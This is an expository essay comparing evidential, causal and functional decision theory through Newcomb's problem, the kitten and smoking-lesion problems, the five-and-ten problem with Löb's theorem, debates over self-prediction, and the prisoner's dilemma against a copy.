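In a variant of the kitten problem, the parasite acts through a craving, which 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel. Petting a kitten has a utility of 1 for people with the craving and −1 for people without it. An agent who notices that she has the craving concludes that she is infected with probability 0.8, whether or not she goes on to pet the kitten. Under EDT, petting it is now worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, as before, but leaving it alone is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so she pets it. An agent who notices that she has no craving puts the probability at 0.2. For her, petting is worth −3 and not petting −2, so she leaves the kitten alone. Before checking for the craving, the EDT agent was comparing people who pet kittens with people who don't, most of whom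 are healthy, but now she compares two actions open to a person with her level of craving.

The original numbers don't fit Eells's story, because petting adds the same utility for infected and healthy people. The parasite therefore can't be influencing their choice by changing what they want, unless the utilities leave something out.

Whether EDT and CDT agree here depends on what produces the choice, which the black-box view leaves out. Infected people might pet kittens because they crave it, or because the parasite moves their hands whatever they want. A researcher who recorded only who was infected and who petted a kitten might collect identical figures in both cases. But noticing one's desires removes the correlation between infection and petting only in the first case, where people act on their desires.

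In a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Eells writes that EDT will deliver correct prescriptions if the decision maker appropriately monitors his deliberation, for example by knowing what his beliefs and desires are. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, because something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong a desire is until they have acted on it.

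If Eells is right, an EDT agent who knows herself well takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that her deliberation would lead her to that choice. He modelled it as a gradual change in the probability she gives to taking both boxes, which rises while that option has the higher evidential value and falls while it has the lower. Following Eells, he assumed that the correlation between her choice and the million fades as she becomes certain what she will do. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. Once it has faded so much that taking one box raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001, the extra $1,000 outweighs that gain and she starts to move back. She gets stuck just short of deciding on one box, unless she started out nearly certain that she would take both.

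Huttegger thinks Skyrms stops her deliberation too early. While her choice is still evidence about the box, a tie between the two options is no reason to stop, because more reflection could turn up something relevant. In his model she goes on examining her beliefs and desires until the correlation is gone, and ends up certain that she will take both boxes. He accepts that this fails if she believes that hidden factors affect her choice, so that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He regards that as a special situation, in which she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent, but it may not be unusual. With Newcomb's payoffs, taking one box is better under EDT if the probability of the million still differs by more than 0.001 between the two choices, and few people know themselves well enough to deny a good predictor that much of an advantage.

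### Whether everyone could follow EDT

A different objection is that the kitten problem is inconsistent if the people in it follow EDT. Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", has raised this objection to the smoking lesion problem, which assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone in the problem is an EDT agent with the same beliefs and utilities, and one option is better than the other, they all choose the same thing, so the lesion can't make any of them more likely to smoke.

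Leong, in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, replies that one can use a decision theory without assuming that the people it is applied to follow it. An agent inside the problem who knows that she follows EDT uses it as her standard for choosing, but her following it is also a fact about the world, which can rule out some of the choices she was meant to compare. An evaluator outside the problem can use EDT to compare people who choose in different ways, and for her the correlation between the lesion and smoking creates no inconsistency.

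This removes the contradiction from the problem, but an EDT agent still has to decide whether the correlation applies to her. In the kitten problem, the −7 describes someone drawn from a mixed population, most of whom presumably never calculated anything. She can't ignore data about people who choose differently from her, or she would have no reason to think that jumping off a cliff is dangerous. But jumping off a cliff injures people whatever led them to jump, while the correlation between the parasite and petting depends on how people choose. She therefore needs to know whether the parasite could also affect how she chooses.

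Demski's objection also depends on the agents having the same utilities. In the variant with the craving, infected people will pet more kittens even if everybody follows EDT, because more of them want to. But Eells's defence works there, and nobody who feels the craving has a reason to avoid petting kittens.

### Choosing more than once

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent who acts, observes the result and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. At each step she has to predict her next observation. A CDT agent bases this prediction on what she has already done and seen. An EDT agent also uses her own choices as evidence, which she can do in two natural ways.

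Under *action-evidential* decision theory, she treats only the action she is about to take as evidence. Under *policy-evidential* decision theory, she treats her whole future policy as evidence, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". CDT doesn't split in this way, because an action set by intervention is no evidence about the hidden state. Intervening on later actions as well therefore doesn't change what the agent should expect to observe next.

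The authors programmed all three theories and ran them on five problems:

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
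| Kitten with a doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent can sign the contract, which costs $300,000 and binds her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, taking the second box would lose her $1,000 overall, so the predictor expects her to take only one. A CDT agent values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000, so she pays $300,000 to commit herself to a choice that an EDT agent makes for free.

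In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once an EDT agent has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so she takes both boxes. Under action-evidential theory, looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000, while taking only the opaque box without looking is worth $990,000. She therefore refuses to look, even though looking costs nothing. A policy-evidential agent would also value "look, then take one box anyway" at $990,000, but she knows she wouldn't follow that plan after looking.

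Only the problem with the doctor separates the two kinds of EDT agent. For a fee of 4, a doctor tests for the parasite and removes it. An agent who skips the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if she is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if she is infected. Neither kind of EDT agent would pet it. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat her refusal as evidence about her health until she meets a kitten. She values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, which is worse than the −4 for going, so she goes. The policy-evidential agent reasons from the outset that she wouldn't pet a kitten and so is probably healthy. She values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so she doesn't go.

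That −3.5 depends on how the model treats an agent who meets no kitten. Because the model requires an action at every step, she still makes an idle second choice, and the calculation in effect gives the choice prescribed by her policy a probability of one half. If that probability were close to 1, the same formula would give about −5.1, and she would go to the doctor after all. The argument about what kind of person she is seems sound, but these numbers don't establish it.

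Unlike either form of EDT, CDT can recommend different actions in two models that give every action and observation the same probability. Any model with several hidden states can be rebuilt with only one, leaving those probabilities unchanged. In the kitten problem, this means treating the parasite as bad luck that follows petting 80% of the time. An EDT agent makes the same choice in both models, but a CDT agent stops petting the kitten in the second. A complete record of what agents did and what then happened to them would fit both models equally well, so it can't determine what CDT recommends. Somebody has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues describe the general principle for doing so as an open question.

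### Actions the agent will never take

In all these problems, the agent's model of the world includes beliefs about her own actions. EDT requires those beliefs to stay uncertain, because calculating P(s | a) involves dividing by P(a), which is impossible if P(a) is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state, so the predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem can be 99% reliable but not infallible.

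Yet they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so she always does the same thing after the same history. The two assumptions are compatible because the probabilities describe what she believes about herself, not how she chooses. They add that the environment contains the agent and might modify her program, so the action she plans may not be the one she takes. They admit that the model and reality will eventually disagree, but assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to her. An agent who could work out her own policy by reading her program would have no good reason to remain uncertain about her actions. She would give probability zero to every action she knew she wouldn't take, and the EDT formula would then be undefined for those actions.

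## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can work out its own decision

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill but not both, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this "five-and-ten problem" to show that an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may get even this wrong. The difficulty is with the outcome-function assumption, because the agent may have no sound way to work out what it would get from the bill it won't take. This difficulty arises without a predictor or a parasite, even though the agent knows exactly how the world works, the options are fixed, and the payment depends only on which bill the agent takes.

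If the agent follows EDT, working out its own choice leads it to divide by zero. Bayesian models make this hard to avoid, because they normally treat agents as logically omniscient, which means that they give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what they know. If such an agent knows its own program, and the program takes the $5 bill, then

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

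The agent then has no value to compare with the $5. Any agent that works out its own choice before it acts can have the same problem, even if, like real agents, it isn't logically omniscient.

The agent needs an *action counterfactual* for each bill, a statement of what would happen if it took that bill, even if it won't. This is especially awkward for a deterministic program, because what it returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's program returns 5, then "the program returns 10" is a mathematical falsehood, like 7 × 8 = 54. The agent has to reason about what would follow if that statement were true, and Demski and Garrabrant think that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle this.

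### An agent that searches for proofs

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities never has to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent, A, and its universe, U. Both are short programs that can refer to each other's code through quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own full text.

```
Agent, A

  1  search for some time for proofs of sentences of the form
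       "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
       where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
  2  if the search finds a proof with x > y:   return 5
  3  otherwise:                                return 10

Universe, U

  4  if A() = 10:   return 10
  5  if A() = 5:    return 5
```

A() is the bill the agent takes and U() is the money it ends up with. In line 1, the agent looks for proofs about what each bill leads to. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill leads to more money, it takes that bill (line 2), and otherwise it takes the $10 bill (line 3). Lines 4 and 5 pay out whichever bill the agent took. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof that $5 is better and takes it, even though the $10 bill would leave it with more money.

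The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can prove basic facts about their own proofs. With □P for "P is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Anyone who trusts the system would accept the quoted statement for every P, but a consistent system can prove that statement only for the P it can already prove.

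The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within the system, to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is "L is provable", since the system can check its own proofs. P follows from those two, so P is provable, and by the assumption of the theorem P is true. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, which gives a proof of "if L is provable, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so L is provable. The system can also prove that L is provable, and so it can prove P.

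For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent's choice of $5 then follows in seven steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof with x > y, since P has x = 5 and y = 0. By line 2, A() = 5.
3. By line 5, U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, "A() = 10" is false. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
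5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 relied only on the code of the two programs, so the system can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Strictly, "provable" has to mean "provable within the agent's search time", so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which is why the search must be long enough.

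The seven steps don't use line 4, so the agent would leave the other bill behind however much it was worth. The agent also believes nothing false, so it has no mistake to discover by thinking more. From line 4 it can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which is consistent with P because the two sentences together imply only that A() is not 10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 bill would get it nothing, and it can prove that because it takes the $5.

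### What the result depends on

The agent must know its own code and the universe's, search for long enough, and read the "if" in "if I take the $10" as the "if" of standard logic. The layout of lines 2 and 3 also matters. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because the agent takes the $5 bill when it finds a proof and the $10 bill only by default. If we swapped these roles, so that a proof in favour of the $10 bill led the agent to take it, the same argument would show that the agent always takes the $10, which is the right answer for an equally bad reason.

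A fairer agent looks for any proof of what the two actions lead to and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs follow from lines 4 and 5 in a few steps. But this depends on the universe U being simple. If we replace U with a long program that pays out the same amounts in a roundabout way, proving the correct payoffs means working through the complications. A spurious proof can skip them, so it may now be the shortest.

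People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this is harmless because she still thinks the $5 is worse and takes the $10. A formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about the $10, which keeps it from ever taking the $10 and learning that the belief is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody yet understands how people avoid this.

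### A little uncertainty

A common suggestion is that an agent can never be certain of its own action, because it can't know its hardware perfectly even if it knows its program. Every action then has a probability above zero, as Everitt and colleagues required in their model, so the agent never divides by zero.

The spurious proof often survives. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning about that 95%. And if the agent does get a number for the $10 bill, nothing guarantees that the number is sensible. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose that it takes the $5 unless this happens, that the chance is one in a million, and that a damaged agent goes on to lose $100 through other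 mistakes. The amounts are only illustrative. For an EDT agent,

take the $10: 10 − 100 = −90

take the $5: 5

so it takes the $5. Its beliefs are again accurate, since the only agents that ever take the $10 really are damaged. But those beliefs concern what could make it take the $10, not what taking the $10 would do. It is the kitten problem again, with the agent's own hardware in place of the parasite.

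### Random exploration

Another remedy is to make the agent take each action now and then. Under *epsilon-exploration*, it acts at random with some small probability, epsilon. If it starts out convinced that the $10 bill is worthless, but plays the five-and-ten game a thousand times and takes that bill in 1% of them, it will get $10 about ten times and can learn what the bill is worth.

Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it would treat exploring as a special case and might learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do. The agent then can't prove in advance which bill it will take, which blocks the spurious proof. But the agent needs many similar games to learn from, so exploration is little use for a choice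 that comes only once or can't be undone.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because doing something unpredictably may have different consequences from doing the same thing as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent interviewing for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants somebody too honest to steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. In a world of epsilon-explorers, a guard who steals once at random may get away with it, because nobody could have predicted the theft or because punishing a one-off accident seems pointless. The agent could learn from such episodes that stealing is profitable. But if it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer will notice and not hire it. The theft is the same act in both cases, but its consequences depend on how the agent came to choose it, so the process-irrelevance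 assumption fails too.

### Cutting the action off from its causes

CDT handles the cosmic ray better. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, Pearl's intervention deletes the arrows into the node for the agent's action, including the one from the cosmic ray. If we set the action to "take the $10", the chance of damage stays at one in a million, and the agent expects to get almost exactly $10. The calculation doesn't divide by the probability of the action, so it works even if that probability is zero.

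This gives the right answer once the graph is drawn, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it isn't obvious how to draw it. An accurate description of a robot has no node for "the robot's action", only many transistors. Drawing a boundary around some of them becomes difficult if the agent runs on several machines. Treating the action as a single thing avoids this problem, but the model may then leave out something important. In their example, the agent may overheat, and some actions take more computation than others. A graph that starts at the action omits the heat produced by choosing it.

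The proof-searching agent doesn't have a causal graph. It has two programs, and no physical event causes a program to have the output it has. The nearest equivalent to an intervention is to replace A() with 10 in lines 4 and 5 and see what U returns. This is easy with two lines, because we can see where the agent's choice enters. If the universe were a description of atoms, somebody would first have to find where the choice enters.

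### Why the agent would have chosen otherwise

Even if we can draw the graph, we may ask what the agent would have been thinking had it chosen differently. In his blog post *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz raises this as a worry about CDT, though he is generally happy with the theory. Suppose you have every reason to choose B, and you do. If you had chosen A, would you have had different beliefs and desires that made A the sensible choice, or would you have had the same ones and chosen A through some glitch in your brain?

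Schwarz thinks both answers lead to trouble. Suppose someone stays away from the edge of a cliff because she is afraid of heights. If she would have gone only because she wasn't afraid, going looks attractive, since going without fear may well be better than staying away in fear. Under the theory, she should then go, as if she could drop her fear at will. It would also follow that whatever she had chosen would have been rational, which seems wrong, since people can surely choose badly.

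If her fear stays the same and a glitch sends her towards the edge, she would presumably turn round at once, puzzled and alarmed, and see a doctor. But that isn't what she wants to know when she considers going to the edge. Saying that either might have happened doesn't help, because combining them keeps the problems of both.

A reader of the post replied that when we imagine a different choice, we hold certain things fixed. If I say "Bob wouldn't have noticed if I had worn a pink shirt today", I imagine having put it on in the morning, not my shirt changing colour in front of him. In the same way, we could stipulate that the walker keeps her fear but keeps walking. Schwarz objected that if somebody asked her why she was going to the edge, she would have to either notice that she had made a bizarre mistake or be unable to notice it.

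In the five-and-ten problem the glitch is harmless, because U pays $10 for taking the $10 regardless of the agent's state of mind. Schwarz's question matters when the agent's state of mind has its own effects, as it does at the cliff, or when the agent can't tell which of those effects belong to the action she is considering.

### No probabilities for one's own options

These remedies let the agent have beliefs about its own choice and try to prevent those beliefs from leading to a bad choice. Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent shouldn't have such beliefs at all. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the principle that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

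People do say things like "it's very unlikely that I shall wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn takes this to mean that the speaker is unlikely to face a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as somebody offering him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place.

Spohn's main argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of her own acts. To choose, she needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then takes the act she likes most, however probable she thought it was that she would take it. Because these probabilities play no part in her decision, nobody could work them out from her choices or preferences.

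The principle rules out more than it seems to. If an event E is more likely when the agent does H than when she doesn't, then

P(H) = (P(E) − P(E | not H)) / (P(E | H) − P(E | not H))

so anyone who gives E a probability has also given one to H. In the kitten problem, the probability of infection was 0.5 overall, 0.8 for people who pet the kitten and 0.2 for people who don't. The probability of petting is therefore (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. By Spohn's principle, a model with all three figures can't represent the agent's own view while she deliberates. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says the same of Newcomb's problem. He concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem, and so can't show a conflict between CDT and its rivals.

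### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. Normally we can measure how probable somebody thinks an event is by the odds at which she will bet on it. Suppose we offer the agent in the five-and-ten problem a ticket that costs $0.90 and pays $1 if she takes the $10 bill. She now has four options:

| | Buy the ticket | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 | $10.10 | $10.00 |
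| Take the $5 | $4.10 | $5.00 |

The best option is to buy the ticket and take the $10. The same is true at any price below $1, so by the usual measure her probability of taking the $10 is 1.

Bets on the $5 bill give even stranger results. She will pay $100 for a ticket that returns $106 if she takes the $5, because she ends up with $5 + $6 = $11. But she will refuse to pay one cent for a ticket that returns $4 on the same condition, because taking the $5 would then leave her with $8.99, less than the $10 she could take instead. Her probability of taking the $5 would seem to be at least 0.94 from the first bet and below 0.0025 from the second. Spohn says this is because her willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the odds.

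Levi takes the argument further, holding that an agent who is choosing must regard every option as seriously possible. If betting rates measure probabilities, she is certain that she will take the $10, so taking the $5 isn't seriously possible and therefore isn't an option. The same reasoning removes all but the best options from every decision, so the rule "choose the best option" would never exclude anything. To avoid this, Levi concludes that she should assign no probabilities to her options.

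In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them on its own. The agent is willing to buy the ticket and take the $10, but if she has any doubt about whether she would take the $10 after buying the ticket, she may well refuse to pay nearly $1 for it. Her probability should depend on the bet she would accept on its own. Levi answers that she can't have that doubt, because "buy the ticket and take the $10" is one of her options and so under her control. If she had to judge the ticket on its own, without control over which bill she took, she wouldn't be deliberating about the bills, and Levi accepts that she can have probabilities in that case.

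Both seem right about the bets they describe, but those bets don't show that she has no opinion about what she will do. A jockey who can lose a race on purpose will back another horse at almost any odds. His bets don't reveal how likely he thinks he is to win, but he may still have a view. Levi concedes much of this. He says his argument assumes that betting rates and probabilities coincide. He also says that an agent could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, though he thinks they would be a useless by-product of deliberation.

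### Whether such probabilities are useless

The probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices may be useful. Skyrms's model of deliberation about Newcomb's problem, for example, works by tracking how the probability of taking both boxes changes as the agent thinks.

The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the thesis. He holds that an agent can have beliefs about what she will do while she deliberates, but that if she regards herself as free, she needn't base them on the evidence she had beforehand. Her beliefs can follow her decision, because the decision makes them true. This gives Levi most of what he wanted, since her past behaviour may suggest that she will take the $5, but she needn't believe that she will while she is deciding.

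Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), attacks the thesis more directly. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his objections:

- Before you start deliberating, you may think it 50% likely that you will choose the red wine tonight. According to the thesis, that probability vanishes when you start to deliberate and another appears when you finish. Neither change comes from updating on evidence in the standard Bayesian way.
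- Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either.
- An onlooker may have a probability for what you will do. You usually know more about yourself than the onlooker does, so it would be odd if you weren't allowed one.

The objection about his wife is the consequence that Spohn had already drawn from his own principle and accepted.

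Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are familiar. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. They allow that one could still count the old 75% as her probability until she replaces it, so part of the dispute is over what to call a probability. They treat deliberation as another kind of updating, in which an agent settles what she herself will do. But what the agent will do depends on her thinking, whereas the butler's guilt doesn't depend on Miss Marple's. Liu and Price agree that the comparison doesn't explain what is special about deliberation. To explain that, they turn to the way an agent knows her own present state of mind. Roughly, she answers "will I take the $10?" by considering whether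 to take it, not by observing herself to discover what she intends.

Another reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts his criticism of some of the arguments but argues that he overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. Its puzzle is whether somebody deciding what to do can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. That seems a better question than whether she assigns a probability to her own choice, and it also applies to the agent in the cosmic-ray example, which went wrong by taking such evidence into account.

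*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker thesis that full information about a free agent and her situation won't always be enough to predict what she does, and that this isn't because she chooses at random. An example would be an agent who hears each prediction and then does the opposite. But this doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem, where anyone who reads the code and knows Löb's theorem can predict the choice.

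### Spohn's revision

Spohn defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that a supporter of CDT should take one. He also raises doubts about his old principle, because someone who adopts a strategy can say how likely she is to perform each act in it, and people regularly predict their own future acts, such as brushing their teeth tonight.

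His new account adds a node to the causal graph for the decision itself, meaning the whole set of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He explains it with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours, and a brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. By noon the scan will be over, so drinking would only make you ill. If you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. If the model contains only the drinking and the scan, CDT recommends not drinking. But the scanner responds to your decision. If you can decide tonight to drink and not reconsider, that decision causes both the $10,000 and the drinking, and the money is worth a few hours of illness.

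In Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem, the decision similarly causes both the act and the prediction. This requires the player to have been committed to taking one box before the prediction, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Spohn calls this requirement the weak part of his account. He still denies that an act matters merely because it is evidence of something. He thinks a smoker in the smoking lesion problem gains nothing by abstaining, but that if the desire to smoke itself caused the cancer, a rational person would avoid having the desire.

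The larger model assigns probabilities to acts, but Spohn didn't abandon the principle. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he limits it to the acts the agent is currently choosing between. He says an agent can predict even those, but only after she has judged one of them best, and the prediction adds nothing to that judgment.

### What the thesis does for the black-box view

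In Spohn's theory, a model that assigns no probabilities to acts can't represent anything as causing them. The acts have no incoming arrows in the causal graph, just as after Pearl's intervention, and Spohn notes that he and Pearl use the same probabilities to evaluate them. The thesis therefore gives a reason for deleting the arrows into the action, but it doesn't specify where in a physical system the action is.

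The kind of model Spohn preferred in 1977 avoids the division by zero, because each act comes with its own probability distribution over consequences and there is no need to divide by the probability of the act. But this is the outcome-function assumption again. The model assumes that what each act leads to is already given, and that is what the agent in the five-and-ten problem was trying to work out.

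We could build the thesis into the agent by forbidding it to draw conclusions about A(). Because lines 4 and 5 mention A(), the agent would then have to treat A() in those lines as a variable and substitute 5 or 10 for it. Someone has to specify where that variable occurs, and whoever poses a decision problem has usually done so already by separating the agent from the rest of the world. So the thesis mostly restates the black-box view, though it adds a plausible account of why a person who is deciding should adopt that view.

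It also assumes that the agent first judges which act is best and only then predicts that she will do it. Spohn can call a self-prediction idle because his agent reasons in this order. The proof-searching agent can't make that judgment until it has a proof about both bills, and the proof it finds depends on which bill it will take. Removing the prediction at the end would be too late to change its choice.

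## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy: which physical systems share a decision process

Which bill the proof-searching agent takes is a mathematical fact about its program. If a second machine runs the same program on the same input, that fact also settles what the second machine does. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Their players are two identical deterministic agents that can't communicate. Each knows that the other is identical and cares only about its own payoff, and they play once. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell:

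| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent's action causes the other's. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, CDT therefore uses the same p for both options:

CDT, cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

CDT, defect: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The copy goes through the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

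The argument for cooperating is that identical deterministic agents with the same input do the same thing, so two of the four outcomes can't happen. The agent will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Many decision theorists nevertheless hold that defecting is rational, for the same reason they favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the other player's cooperation in place of the million.

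The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability r. For an EDT agent, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

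Process irrelevance fails in this game. Suppose both machines run a program that defects, but a cosmic ray makes one of them cooperate. The copy still defects, so the damaged machine receives 0. If the shared program had been one that cooperates, the machine would have received 2 for the same act.

### Matching by accident

Equal outputs don't show that two machines are related in this way. Suppose the agent cooperates with a machine that has one wire and always cooperates. An observer who records only the outputs can't distinguish this pair from two copies that both cooperate. But defecting would have got the agent 3 against the one-wire machine and only 1 against a copy.

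Testing the machines on more inputs would expose the wire, but it wouldn't always be enough. An opponent could run on a lookup table with the same entries as the agent's policy. If somebody filled in the table by running the agent's program, the entries would have been different had the program given different answers. That isn't true if somebody filled it in at random and the entries happened to match. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two cases, because the tables are identical.

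Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use pocket calculators to distinguish *subjunctive dependence* from mere correlation. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another on the other side of the world will show 7336 too, even if it has a different design. Two calculators may also both be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink. They say that the two displays subjunctively depend on the same function, addition, while the colours are merely correlated.

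Two systems can be subjunctively dependent without sharing a common cause. Calculators on Earth share a history, but aliens who discovered arithmetic independently could build one that also showed 7336. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the sum had come out differently.

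### Choosing the output of a function

In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes its beliefs, goals and observations as inputs. It asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, and supposes that the output changes wherever something computes the function or predicts it by modelling it. With F for the output of the agent's function on its present inputs, and E for the expected value:

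CDT: choose the a with the highest E(u | do(action = a))

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(u | do(F = a))

Both theories use Pearl's intervention, but on different nodes of the graph. In the game against a copy, arrows run from F to both players' actions. Setting F to "cooperate" gives the agent a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so an arrow also runs from F to the prediction. An FDT agent gives the two options the same values as an EDT agent does, so it takes one box. In the kitten problem, no arrow runs from F to the parasite, because the parasite doesn't model the agent. Choosing to pet the kitten doesn't change the probability of infection, so an FDT agent pets it, as a CDT agent would. FDT therefore gives both answers that Everitt and colleagues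 counted as winning.

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the agent has already seen what the predictor did. In one example, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has no reason to pay. She knows this in advance, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves her behind. An FDT agent pays, because if her decision function output "don't pay" in the city, the driver would probably have detected that in the desert and left her there. For the same reason, she takes only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

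FDT opens the black box only far enough to represent which function the agent computes and what else depends on it. It ignores how much memory or time the computation takes, and it counts calculators of different designs as computing the same function. The options still come from outside the theory, as does the graph, which has a node for the agent's function and arrows to everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they require this structure as an input, and that working it out from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl has methods for inferring causal arrows from data, but nobody has equivalent methods for the arrows from the function's node. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), another defence of FDT, adds that a full statement of the theory needs a notion of similarity, presumably because many predictors and opponents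 will only resemble the agent.

### Paying for what didn't happen

Even with the graph in place, critics reject some of FDT's recommendations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a choice between two open boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that you would take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it expected you to take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if your function had output "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

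MacAskill thinks someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one she likes best, and that any plausible decision theory must be consistent with this. Demski replied in a comment that we should judge the problem by the probabilities used to set it up. People who would take the left box even if they saw a bomb save $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. To Demski, objecting that this policy turns out badly in the remaining case is like objecting to a good bet after losing it.

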